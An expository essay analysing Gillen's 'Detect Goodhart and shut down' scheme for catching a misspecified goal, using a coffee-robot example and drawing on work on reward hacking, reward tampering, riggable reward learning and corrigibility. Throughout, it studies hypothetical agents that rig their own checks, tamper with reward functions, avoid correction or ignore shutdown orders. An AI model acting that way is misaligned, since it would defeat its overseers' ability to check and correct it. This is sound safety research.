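Another option is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the original definition to just two, the best policy for the repaired proxy and a reference policy. The proxy is hackable only if it ranks them in the wrong order. For the coffee robot, the reference could be leaving the user without coffee, and the condition would be that the plan made for *g* isn't worse than that. This is a sensible minimum, though a plan to steal a neighbour's cup might pass if the designers cared more about coffee than about the neighbour.

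For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues found that an unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that their proof works only if the policies don't all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state. But the proof constructs the proxy by altering the true reward until two policies tie, so designers would already have to know the true reward. There may also be very little room to alter it. In one example with two states and two actions, reward functions can rank the four deterministic policies in 12 of the 24 conceivable orders. In each of the 12, only one pair of policies can be made to tie without making all four tie.

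Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't rely on a learned reward function as a specification to optimise. They recommend using it to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. Gillen's algorithm also examines what the optimiser produces, so the theorem doesn't imply that his agent must shut down. But the algorithm needs something to validate the plan against.

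### Errors in the held-back statements

The validation goal *q* is also a specification, so it can be wrong in the same ways as *g*. If it includes something the designers don't care about, *h* is false for a good goal, as when the statement about the kettle rules out the forgotten flask. If it leaves out a harm, *h* can be true for a bad one. The designers could write a third list to check *q*, but that list might be wrong too. Gillen comes close to acknowledging this when he writes that the main difficulty is "correctly specifying" the fact that *g* is correctly specified. The instructions for building *h* therefore use the phrase that *h* was supposed to explain.

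A validation set in machine learning has less of this problem. The researcher who set aside five of her fifteen measurements didn't make those five up, so they could show that her curve was wrong. But the designers write both *g* and *q*, and splitting one list into two doesn't add anything they left out. If it never occurs to them that a robot in a hurry might scald a cat, neither list will include burns.

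They could ask somebody else to write *q*, much as NASA had an independent group test the Shuttle's software. A second group is less likely to overlook the same things, although both would probably overlook whatever seems too obvious to mention. At some point people have to stop checking and rely on their own judgement. An error in *q* does harm only if *q* misjudges the plan for *g*, so the check still has some value. But the error does mean that *h* stands for "*g* looks acceptable by the standard of *q*", and the agent will treat this as if it were the first reading.

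The world model can also introduce errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines them much as Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking. A world model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. The paper argues that exploitation, like hacking, is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. On finite sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy reward don't guarantee an unexploitable model. However, the damage is guaranteed to be limited if the planning horizon is short enough.

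This matters for *h* because Gillen uses one world model both to make the plan and to check it. A model that leaves out the cost of twelve deliveries lets the café plan pass the check, and the omission may be part of why the optimiser chose that plan. Even if the designers had written both lists perfectly, *h* would still be wrong.

### Finding "noise" in a world model

Someone has to translate even a perfect list into the variables of the agent's world model. Gillen sets aside this problem, known as ontology identification. The model contains whatever variables were useful for prediction during training, and several may seem to fit the same word on the list.

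A robot's world model might predict what its microphone will record, how the air in each room will vibrate, and whether someone in the next room will complain. The statement "there will be no loud noises in the house" could be about any of these. The three predictions usually change together, so a designer looking for "noise" in the model could choose any of them. But if the robot covers its microphone with a towel and then drops a tray, the model will predict a quiet recording along with strong vibrations and a likely complaint.

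"The number of people in the house" is no easier. The model might count faces on the cameras, phones on the wireless network or warm bodies in the rooms. A delivery driver who keeps his helmet on and leaves his phone in the van is missing from the first two counts. A robot using either of those counts would still treat the statement as true with twelve such drivers in the hall. The designers themselves may not know whether to count a driver who leans through the doorway to put the cup on a shelf.

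The right translation can also change as the agent learns. A robot might start with a model of rooms and objects, then learn a finer model of heat and moving air that predicts better. The new model may have nothing that corresponds neatly to the old variable for a person. If *q* still refers to that variable, the check may stop working just as the agent becomes more capable.

A bad translation probably does more damage in *g* than in *q*. The optimiser searches for plans that satisfy *g*, so if "hot coffee" really refers to the reading of a temperature sensor, the search favours plans that warm the sensor. If "noise" appears only in *q* and the planner has no information about *q*, the search doesn't favour plans that muffle the microphone. The microphone then only has to be a fair guide to noise for plans that weren't designed to fool it. This is an advantage of holding statements back,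 although Gillen doesn't mention it. The advantage is limited, because a plan that is strange for other reasons can accidentally stop the microphone from measuring noise accurately. For example, a robot that floods the house to cool a burning kettle might ruin the microphone.

### Learning from people instead

Instead of writing *q*, the designers could let the agent learn from people whether its goal is right. A person's objection would then be evidence against *g*, and an agent unsure of *g* would have a reason to consider it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of Soares's paper on corrigibility, named the weakness of this approach the problem of fully updated deference. The agent defers to people because they have information that it lacks. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from them, it has no reason to defer and acts on its own conclusion. If its method of learning from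 people's behavior was faulty, they can no longer correct it by objecting, because it has already taken their objections into account.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a simple version of this. A person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The reward of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as how hot or how strong a cup of coffee is. The person knows the weights but sometimes gives a poor order, and the robot estimates the weights from the orders. If its estimate converges on the true weights, in the long run the robot follows an order only when it is the best one. This is desirable if the robot understands what people care about, because it then does better than a robot that follows their poor orders.

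Milli and colleagues found that a robot with an incomplete list of features is less obedient than it should be and can do worse than one that follows every order. Irrelevant extra features are less harmful. They make the robot more obedient than it needs to be, but it still does better than a blindly obedient one.

Milli and colleagues therefore gave the robot a way to detect missing features. During a trial period, the robot follows every order. For each order, it calculates what weights it would infer if that order were the first it had ever received, and checks whether it would then have chosen the ordered action itself. If the robot has the right features and uses this method of estimation, its choice should almost always match the order. If the two often differ, the robot stops using its own estimate and follows orders from then on.

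Suppose the robot measures only heat and strength, and the user can have a cup that is cool and weak, lukewarm and medium, or hot and strong. She asks for the middle one because it is in her favourite mug. If she liked heat and strength, she should have asked for the hot, strong cup, and if she disliked them, the cool, weak one. No set of weights makes the middle cup the single best choice, so her request suggests that she cares about something the robot doesn't measure.

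In simulations with ten possible actions and a trial period of ten orders, the robot with this check earned more than the robot without it when features were missing, and did as well when none were. The check has the same purpose as Gillen's *h* but gets its evidence from a person's choices, so nobody has to write down what a good plan avoids. But it needs a person who keeps giving orders, both to run the check and to take over if the robot fails it, so obedience is a poor fallback when nobody is present.

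Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that this check detects only some kinds of error. In his first example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. Only the person knows which case it is. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action no matter what the person recommends.

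A faulty robot meets the bad case 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Even if every other case yielded the maximum of 2, the overall average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so the person would do better without the robot. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't change this. The faulty robot is uncertain which case it is in but certain of the sign, so it expects to gain by carrying on and ignores her.

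The second example targets the trial period. A person can choose between a good action and a bad one, but the robot's model treats them as the same action, and whenever the robot acts on its own it does the bad one. During the trial, the person keeps choosing the good action. According to the robot's model, its predictions are perfect, so it passes the check and then does the bad action forever. Carey points out that if the good action was to shut down, the robot has passed a test for misspecification and can now permanently ignore orders to stop.

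Gillen's check would handle some of these errors better than others. A sign error in *g* needn't affect *q*, so the two lists could disagree and the agent would stop. But a robot mistakenly given the goal of keeping hot coffee *off* the desk could do nothing and still pass the check. Doing nothing satisfies seven of the nine statements in Gillen's coffee example, and his own rule would exclude the other two, which are about the kettle and the coffee grounds. The robot would fail to provide coffee but would do no harm. A sign error in *h* would be much worse, since the agent would pursue *g* exactly when the check failed.

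Carey's second example applies here almost unchanged. If the agent's world model doesn't distinguish the user's cup from her neighbour's, the agent will treat taking the neighbour's cup as fetching the user's own. No statement about whose coffee it is can help, because the agent evaluates the statement with the same model.

Carey concludes that a last resort should depend on as little as possible. He would like a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify its code, that works even if the reward function, the beliefs and the set of actions are all wrong. A hard-coded shutdown works in the first game. The person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the faulty robot can still avoid shutdown if it can find a route on which the order never reaches it. By Carey's standard, *h* depends on a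 lot, because it works only if the optimiser, the world model, the translation and *q* all work well enough at the same time.

### Stopping before the proxy fails

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the specification is imperfect rather than trying to establish whether it is correct. They ask how far it might be from the true goal, and stop optimising before the difference can do harm.

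The method represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. Together, all possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction. The difference between the proxy and the true reward is then the angle between their directions. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

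Suppose training starts inside the gemstone and moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises as well. Eventually the path hits a face and turns to slide along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy. After the turn, the true reward may keep rising or start to fall. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, which increases the risk that the true reward will fall. This is why optimising the proxy tends to help at first but may hurt later.

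Suppose the designers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A step can lower some reward in that range only if the angle between the step and the proxy, added to θ, exceeds 90 degrees. The agent therefore measures how much proxy reward it gains per unit of distance and stops when this falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight along the proxy. For a θ of 30 degrees, sin θ is one half, so training stops when the agent gains less than half as much per unit of distance as it would by moving straight along the proxy.

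Karwowski and colleagues tested this with randomly drawn reward functions in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Almost any two different reward functions drawn at random are hackable on the set of all policies, which suggests that hackability is much more common than actual harm. With the rule, the true reward never fell. But stopping early also gave up real improvements, and the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the size and type of environment.

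The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than the bound θ, and the outcome can then be as bad as if nobody had used the rule. In the discussion under the LessWrong version of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this misses the central problem. He argued that a good approximation is safe, because optimising a proxy that is never wrong by more than a small amount loses at most twice that amount of true value. In the familiar disasters, the proxy stops being an approximation at all, which he calls a failure of generalisation. For example, when the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and from then on the number of dead snakes had almost nothing to do with what the British wanted.

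One of the researchers replied that the difference lies in how one measures distance. Their angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, even those that hardly ever occur. If two rewards agree about ordinary snake-killing but disagree about snake farms, someone who has seen only ordinary snake-killing may think the rewards are close even when the angle between them is large. The mathematics therefore covers snake farms, but a designer who hasn't thought of them will choose too small a θ. The researcher conceded that many of the numbers the method uses are hard to estimate.

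Too large a θ can also make an agent stop too early. Another commenter imagined an agent that plays Mario and gets a point for every step to the right. At first, moving right also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so a reward for falling into pits would rise too, then drop once Mario learned to jump. An agent that had to protect every reward that rose at the start would stop before it cleared the first obstacle. Someone pointed out in reply that a tight enough bound on the angle excludes a reward for falling into pits, but had a low opinion of the existing methods for finding such a bound.

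Gillen's check is less exposed to Wentworth's objection than the stopping rule because it examines the plan that the optimiser actually returns, which is where a failure of generalisation would appear. The designers don't have to estimate in advance how closely *g* follows their wishes across all plans. A snake farm would fail a held-back statement that the number of live snakes goes down, even if its writer had never imagined a farm. For the stopping rule, Karwowski and colleagues suggest that designers could estimate θ if they had an expensive way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgement.

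## Making correctness a fact the agent cannot influence

The check is useless under any reading of *h* if the agent can decide the result. The coffee robot could delete every statement in *q* that the café plan breaks, and the plan would then pass. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Gillen warns that an agent that treats *h* as something it can influence will push *h* in whichever direction it values more. He wants the agent to treat *h* like something it cannot change, such as a logical fact or a fact about the past.

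Whether 7,919 is a prime number is a logical fact. The robot can work out the answer, make a mistake or break the calculator, but it can't change whether the number is prime. It also can't change whether it rained last night, although it could spoil its evidence by hosing down the pavement. Gillen thinks a world model should handle such facts naturally, because agents have many beliefs about the past and constantly collect information about it. He admits that building this particular belief into an advanced AI could still be very difficult.

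A reader doubted that an agent could have such a belief without error. The reader argued that the agent can affect whether its plan passes the check, so if it believes otherwise, its beliefs are false or inconsistent. Gillen replied that his agent has only true beliefs and knows that it could manipulate the test. This is coherent if the test and *h* are different. The robot can tamper with the test, as it can wet the pavement, without changing *h*. A result that the robot knows it has faked also gives it no information about *h*.

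### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when an agent cannot influence which reward function is correct. It studies agents that learn what to value while they are already acting on it. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward function that a person wrote on a note in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can read the note but cannot change what was written. If the instruction instead refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself and choose a reward function that is easy to maximise.

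In their model, an agent takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each. The complete record is a history. A learning process takes each complete history *y* and returns a probability for every reward function the agent might end up with. Let *e*(*y*) be the average of those reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The process is **unriggable** if, for every partial history *x*, the sum over all complete histories

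Σ P(*y* | *x*, π, ξ) · *e*(*y*)

is the same for every policy π. Here ξ is the agent's prior, the probabilities it gives at the start to the various environments it might be in. In other words, no choice of policy changes the reward function that the agent will learn on average. If some choice does, the process is **riggable**.

A reward-learning process is **uninfluenceable** if the environment determines how likely each reward function is, and the agent learns only by working out which environment it is in. The agent's policy can affect how much it learns, but not how likely each reward function is in that environment.

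Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. An experiment may change the probability an agent assigns to an environment, but whichever experiment the agent picks, the average of its possible later probabilities equals its present one. Since the reward function depends only on the environment, the agent's choice of experiment can't change the average reward function either.

Armstrong and his colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and treats the first answer as final. The reward function for bankers is easy to satisfy and yields 10. The one for doctors yields 1. The child can ask either parent, and the kind of learning depends on what the child believes they will say:

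| The child's belief at the start | Average result of asking the mother | Average result of asking the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | unriggable but influenceable |
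| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | banker | doctor | riggable |

In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. It would ask the mother even if doing so reduced its reward by 1 whichever career it ended up with, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than the 1 it gets by asking the father. The child asks her to end up with the easier reward function, even though asking her is worse according to both. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward in this way.

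The middle row is less obvious. Suppose the environment did determine the right career, and take an environment where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is right, so banking must be right in every environment where she says it, including this one. But a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain that medicine is right, so medicine must be right in this environment too. They can't both be right, so the right career depends partly on whom the child asks.

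In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guessed that an unriggable process resembles a treatment with no average effect, and an uninfluenceable one resembles a treatment with no effect on any individual. For example, a drug that helps half of all patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, but it affects every patient. In the middle row, switching parents changes the child's career in half of the environments, and the changes cancel out.

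The child follows the same rule in all three rows, so the rule alone doesn't determine whether the learning is riggable. For *h*, the designers would therefore need to know what the agent believes about the ways it could run the check, as well as what the check's code says.

### Why unriggable is too weak

An agent can exploit a process even if it cannot change the average result. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess. Its goal is normally to win, but before the toss it can choose to swap the goals and not the colours, so that it aims to lose. Either way, the probability that its goal is White's victory is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

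The same thing could happen to *h*. Suppose the cafés are open on half of all mornings. On those mornings, the plan for *g* is to order from all twelve, and it fails the check. On the other mornings, the plan is to boil the kettle, and it passes. Let shutdown be worth 1, and let pursuing *g* be worth the chance of getting coffee. That chance is 0.99 from the cafés and 0.9 from the kettle. With an accurate check, the robot's expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

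Suppose the robot can swap the meanings of "pass" and "fail" before it knows whether the cafés are open. It would then order from the cafés when they are open and shut down when they are closed, which is worth 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.995. The chance of pursuing *g* is still one half, but the robot now pursues it on exactly the mornings when it should have shut down. Gillen therefore needs *h* itself to be uninfluenceable, since requiring only that the agent can't change the pass rate would not prevent this.

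Unriggable and uninfluenceable processes are closer than these examples suggest. Armstrong and colleagues proved that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. In the middle row of the table, the child behaves as if each pair of parents' answers determined one reward function. But if both parents would say banker, that function is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward, which neither parent had in mind. The theorem guarantees that some uninfluenceable fact would explain the agent's behaviour, but designers also need it to be the fact they meant.

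### The agent that avoided asking

In the third version of the envelope example, somebody tells the agent to maximise what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there. Armstrong and colleagues use this idea to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They pick a default policy and make the reward function depend on what the agent would have learned by following it.

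They compared this counterfactual agent with a standard one on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts with the father one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. Money lies to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Before asking anyone, an agent assigns each reward function a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east to the mother, so its reward function is whichever she would name. The experiment treats her answer as correct.

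Both agents used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to in each state. Armstrong and colleagues ran it 1,000 times for each setup. In the most informative setup, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent's prior already assigns this a probability of 1.

The standard agent could ask the father and then fetch the stethoscope, which takes three moves and is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it instead takes the money without asking anyone, its reward function still gives half weight to a banker's reward function, so it values this option at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It therefore learns to go straight for the money, which is worth −0.1 under the correct reward function. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the stethoscope and gets 0.9.

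The standard agent already knows from its prior what either parent would say. But its reward function changes only when it hears the answer, so by never asking, it can keep the one that yields more reward.

Two other setups produced milder failures:

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Value by its own reckoning | True value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
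| Both say doctor | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The mother says banker, the father doctor | walks to the mother and back, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the standard agent wastes four moves hearing an answer it could have predicted. In the third, it asks the wrong parent, so it loses the reward whenever the two disagree. When the agents believe the parents will agree but don't know which answer they will give, the process is already uninfluenceable and both agents reach 5.2.

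In this very small experiment, an agent with 36 possible states learned to avoid an unwelcome answer, so the failure doesn't require sophisticated reasoning. The experiment doesn't measure how often larger systems would do the same.

The first row shows an ambiguity in Gillen's scheme. Only a non-rigged test is supposed to change the agent's belief about *h*. If the belief changes only after the robot *runs* the test, the robot resembles the standard agent. It may expect the café plan to fail, put off the test, and meanwhile act on a goal that is still partly *g*.

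If *h* depends on what the test *would* show, the robot gains nothing by putting the test off. But if the robot can predict the result by other means, it has already learned *h*, so the test is no longer its only source of evidence. Gillen's semi-formal rule refers to what would happen "counterfactually", which fits this second reading. The second reading is safer than the first, but it means giving up the single source of evidence he wanted.

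### The policy counterfactual

Armstrong had already published a version of this construction, with a proof. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to adults at the door and later sells drinks at the bar. The robot gains a reward of 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one. It also loses 1 whenever it asks for identification or a human has to correct a wristband, but humans check only one customer in a hundred.

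Half of the customers are adults, and two-thirds of customers look their true age. If the robot goes by appearance at the door, it expects about 0.5 per customer. If it gives everybody a wristband, it expects 0.99, so it does that and serves the teenagers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to make the reward for drinks depend on a different event. They replace *X*, "the customer has a wristband", with *Y*, "the customer would have a wristband if the robot always checked identification". After a history *x*, the probability of *Y* is

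P(*Y* | *x*) = Σ P(*s* | *x*) · P(*X* | *s*, π₀),

where the sum covers every possible starting state *s* and π₀ is the default policy, here "always check". The first factor is the robot's belief about how things stood at the start, in this case whether the customer is an adult. The second is the chance that the default policy would have led from there to a wristband.

*Y* is unriggable (their Theorem 7) because neither factor contains the policy that the robot will follow from now on, so no choice of policy can shift the result. A robot with this reward gives wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes are adults. The default policy would be terrible to follow, with an expected reward of −1 per customer, but the robot only has to work out what would have happened under it.

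Neither Armstrong and O'Rourke nor Gillen compare the two schemes, but they match closely:

| Policy counterfactual | Gillen's scheme |
|---|---|
| Default policy π₀ | carry out the plan that the optimiser makes for *g* alone |
| Event *X* | the plan satisfies *q* |
| Counterfactual event *Y* | *h* |
| Reward if *Y* holds | *g* |
| Reward if *Y* does not hold | shutdown |

Suppose the coffee robot starts at nine o'clock and doesn't know whether the cafés are open. If they are open, the default policy leads to twelve orders and *q* fails. If they are closed, the robot uses the kettle and *q* holds. The probability of *h* is therefore the probability that the cafés were closed at nine. The robot can look out of the window to find out. It could also cut off the street's electricity at 9:01, but that wouldn't change *h*, because it wouldn't change which cafés were open at nine.

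Armstrong and O'Rourke chose a default policy that gives a trustworthy answer about the customer's age, while Gillen uses the policy that the designers fear, because he wants to know what it would lead to. The proof works for either default, because it requires only that the default stays the same whatever the agent does.

If this match is right, *h* has a precise definition and a probability that Gillen's agent can't shift. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that their *Y* is uninfluenceable, a stronger property that also rules out the chess agent's trick. But the theorem has conditions that Gillen's sketch doesn't clearly meet.

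### What "right now" refers to

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows and uses the true model of its world. If its model is wrong, they write, the calculation must use the agent's model and not the true one. A robot that mistakenly believes the cafés are closed will then wrongly conclude that *h* is true, even though it has no reason to manipulate the answer.

The calculation also has to use the same model throughout. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what happens otherwise. One version of a model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while a later version stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A goal defined on those numbers would then favour the opposite behaviour, though nothing outside the agent has changed. Gillen's scheme does not prevent this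 kind of change.

A second condition is that the starting point lies in the past. Gillen defines *h* by what would happen if the optimiser planned for *g* "right now". If "right now" means the moment of the test, the robot can prepare for it. It could phone the cafés with a false warning about a gas leak, wait until they close, and run the test. The optimiser would find only the kettle, and the plan would pass.

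The trick fails if "right now" means the moment when somebody switched the robot on. But Gillen hopes to extend the scheme to an agent that discovers halfway through a task that its plan breaks a held-back statement. If the reference point stays fixed at the start, that discovery is only evidence about what the original plan would have done. To test its goal afresh, the agent needs a later reference point, and the actions it took before that point can influence the result.

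The phrase also leaves open which optimiser, world model and validation goal the test uses. They could be frozen copies from the moment the robot started, or whatever the robot's memory contains when it runs the test. Each choice has a cost:

| Component | If the test uses the editable version | If the test uses a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | the robot can delete the statements that the café plan breaks | statements that the designers add later have no effect |
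| World model | the robot can remove the cost of deliveries | the test repeats old mistakes that the robot has since corrected |
| Optimiser | the robot can weaken the search until it finds only the kettle | the test describes an old optimiser while a stronger one makes the real plan |

Only the frozen copies match the theorem. They are like the note that somebody wrote an hour ago. The robot can still damage the hardware that stores them, but that destroys evidence about *h* without changing *h* itself.

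Everitt and colleagues studied the same choice for reward functions. In their gridworld, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. A user corrects the reward function if the agent walks past them. Two squares let the agent flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. A standard agent, which maximises whatever reward it will later receive, sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

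One of their remedies is to have the agent judge every possible future by its current reward function. Flipping the rewards is then pointless, because the agent evaluates the result by the old values. The other remedy is to make the reward function depend on a hidden fact that the agent can't affect, as the policy counterfactual does. They conclude that the first approach has to deal with agents whose goals differ from one moment to the next, and that the second is harder to specify and needs more computation. Gillen's scheme seems to need both: a hidden fact *h* and frozen versions of the components that define it.

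*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) makes some progress in turning the first approach into working software. It applies the approach to agents that learn from stored experience, and uses counterfactual forecasts to filter individual updates. A related method, from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), leaves the agent able to influence a sensitive variable but gives it no credit for doing so. The method scores an action only by the effects that travel along approved causal paths, with the other variables behaving as they naturally would. For the coffee robot, this would mean counting the coffee that an action produces, except any that it produces by changing the check.

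### The cost of a frozen check

Suppose the designers realise, an hour after switching the robot on, that *q* should have included "nobody else loses their coffee". If *h* refers to a frozen *q*, adding the statement to the list has no effect, because the robot's goal still depends on the old list. The robot would disregard the new list, much as it would disregard a note it had put in the envelope itself.

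Armstrong and colleagues concede this drawback, writing that a learning process that humans can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designers' changes depend on what they see, which depends partly on the agent. For example, they may add a statement to *q* if they see the robot steal a cup, but not if it waits until they leave the room. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designers therefore have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. They may also have to solve what Armstrong and colleagues call the symbol grounding problem, which here means defining "asking" and "parent" for the agent. Gillen's designers have a similar task in translating *q* into the world model.

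Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly write that the policy counterfactual is of no use if people want the event *X* to give them actual control over the agent, since the agent responds to what would have happened rather than what did happen. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the default policy.

This is a serious drawback because *q* can be as faulty as *g*, and once *q* is frozen, neither the robot nor the people who wrote it can change it.

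Everitt and colleagues found that an agent that judges the future by its present goal may or may not resist correction, depending largely on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it expects that a changed reward function would change what it does, it has a reason to prevent the change. In their gridworld, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though it will keep pursuing its present goal whatever happens has no such reason, and it passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

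They suggest combining this second kind of planning with a learning process the agent can't influence. The agent wouldn't try to stop people from replacing the process if it caused trouble. It also wouldn't protect the process from accidents, so designers have to decide which danger worries them more.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a more general way to build goals that lead an agent to accept updates. Hudson first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty. He then scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent picks the action with the highest score and ignores everything after it, because the score already includes the long-run consequences.

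Suppose a robot can walk straight to its target, which is worth 1 if nobody stops it, or first take a detour to disable the shutdown signal, which is worth 0.9 because of the delay. Normally it would refuse shutdown if it could, and otherwise take the detour. With the transformed goal, walking straight there scores 1 whether or not the robot accepts shutdown, and the detour scores 0.9. With a bonus of 0.01 for accepting shutdown, the best option is to walk straight there and stop if asked, which scores 1.01.

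Hudson proves that this works without loss of performance for nearly any goal, under a condition on how the environment responds to the agent. But the agent has no reason to avoid an action that happens to block updates with no downside, so the designers have to make sure that blocking updates always has one. The proof also excludes goals that assign value to their own contents. Gillen's wrapper goal *u* seems to be excluded if *h* depends on an editable *q*, because editing *q* changes how well the robot does by *u*. If *q* is frozen, the proof seems to apply to *u*.

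The robot could then plan as if its current *q* were permanent and still accept a new one. The designers' corrections would remain riggable in Armstrong's sense, since the robot's behaviour affects which corrections they send, but the robot would gain nothing by steering them. However, somebody would have to notice the missing statement and send the update, and Gillen's design was meant to work without such a person.

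## Whether the agent would still gain by rigging the test

Even if the coffee robot can't change *h*, it can probably change the result of the test. It could overwrite a "fail" in its own log, or give the check a harmless plan it doesn't intend to follow. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Gillen calls this "managing the news", and he claims that an agent with the goal *u* wouldn't want to do it.

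### Good news and good outcomes

Managing the news means acting to receive good evidence rather than to bring about a good outcome. The idea comes from a debate in decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news if you learned you had taken it, while causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out the difference in 1978. In 1981 David Lewis, who defended the causal theory, criticised the evidential theory for recommending an irrational policy of managing the news.

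Suppose a gene causes both heart disease and a taste for coffee, while coffee itself is harmless. The gene is present in 80% of coffee drinkers and 20% of other people. A woman who doesn't know whether she has the gene values a healthy heart at 100 and her coffee at 1. Under the evidential theory, drinking coffee is worth 0.2 × 100 + 1 = 21 and abstaining is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, so she should abstain. But giving up coffee won't remove the gene. The causal theory therefore uses the same probability of having it for both actions, so drinking coffee is worth 1 more than abstaining.

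Gillen uses the phrase for the cruder act of rigging a test so that the agent can keep pursuing *g*. The woman's abstinence is at least some evidence that she lacks the gene, but a "pass" that the robot has faked is no evidence of *h*. Even evidential decision theory therefore gives the robot no reason to rig the test, unless the decision to rig it is itself evidence that *h* is true.

### What rigging is worth

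Gillen gives no numbers, so here is a small example to check his claim. Suppose achieving *g* is worth 1 if *h* is true, meaning *g* is sound, and pursuing *g* is worth 0 if *h* is false. Shutting down is worth 0 if *h* is true and *s* = 0.5 if *h* is false. The robot thinks *h* is true with probability 0.7.

| What the robot does | Value if *h* is true | Value if *h* is false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
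| Pursues *g* without a test | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shuts down without a test | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Runs a free, accurate test and acts on the result | 1 | 0.5 | **0.85** |
| Rigs the test to return "pass", then pursues *g* | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Rigs the test to return "fail", then shuts down | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Makes *h* true, then pursues *g* | 1 | – | **1** |

Gillen is right so far. Rigging the test to return "pass" is worth as much to the robot as not running it, and less if the tampering takes any effort. An accurate test is worth 0.15 more than no test because it lets the robot shut down when *g* is faulty.

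The last row is the exception. If the robot can change *h* itself, it gets 1 and has no use for a test. It would give up as much as 0.15 to do this, even if it could run an accurate test without giving up anything. The gain shrinks as *s* rises and reaches zero when *s* is 1. Gillen's argument therefore holds only if rigging changes the test result without changing *h*. Overwriting the log changes only the result, but deleting statements from *q* also changes *h* if *h* refers to whatever *q* contains when the test runs.

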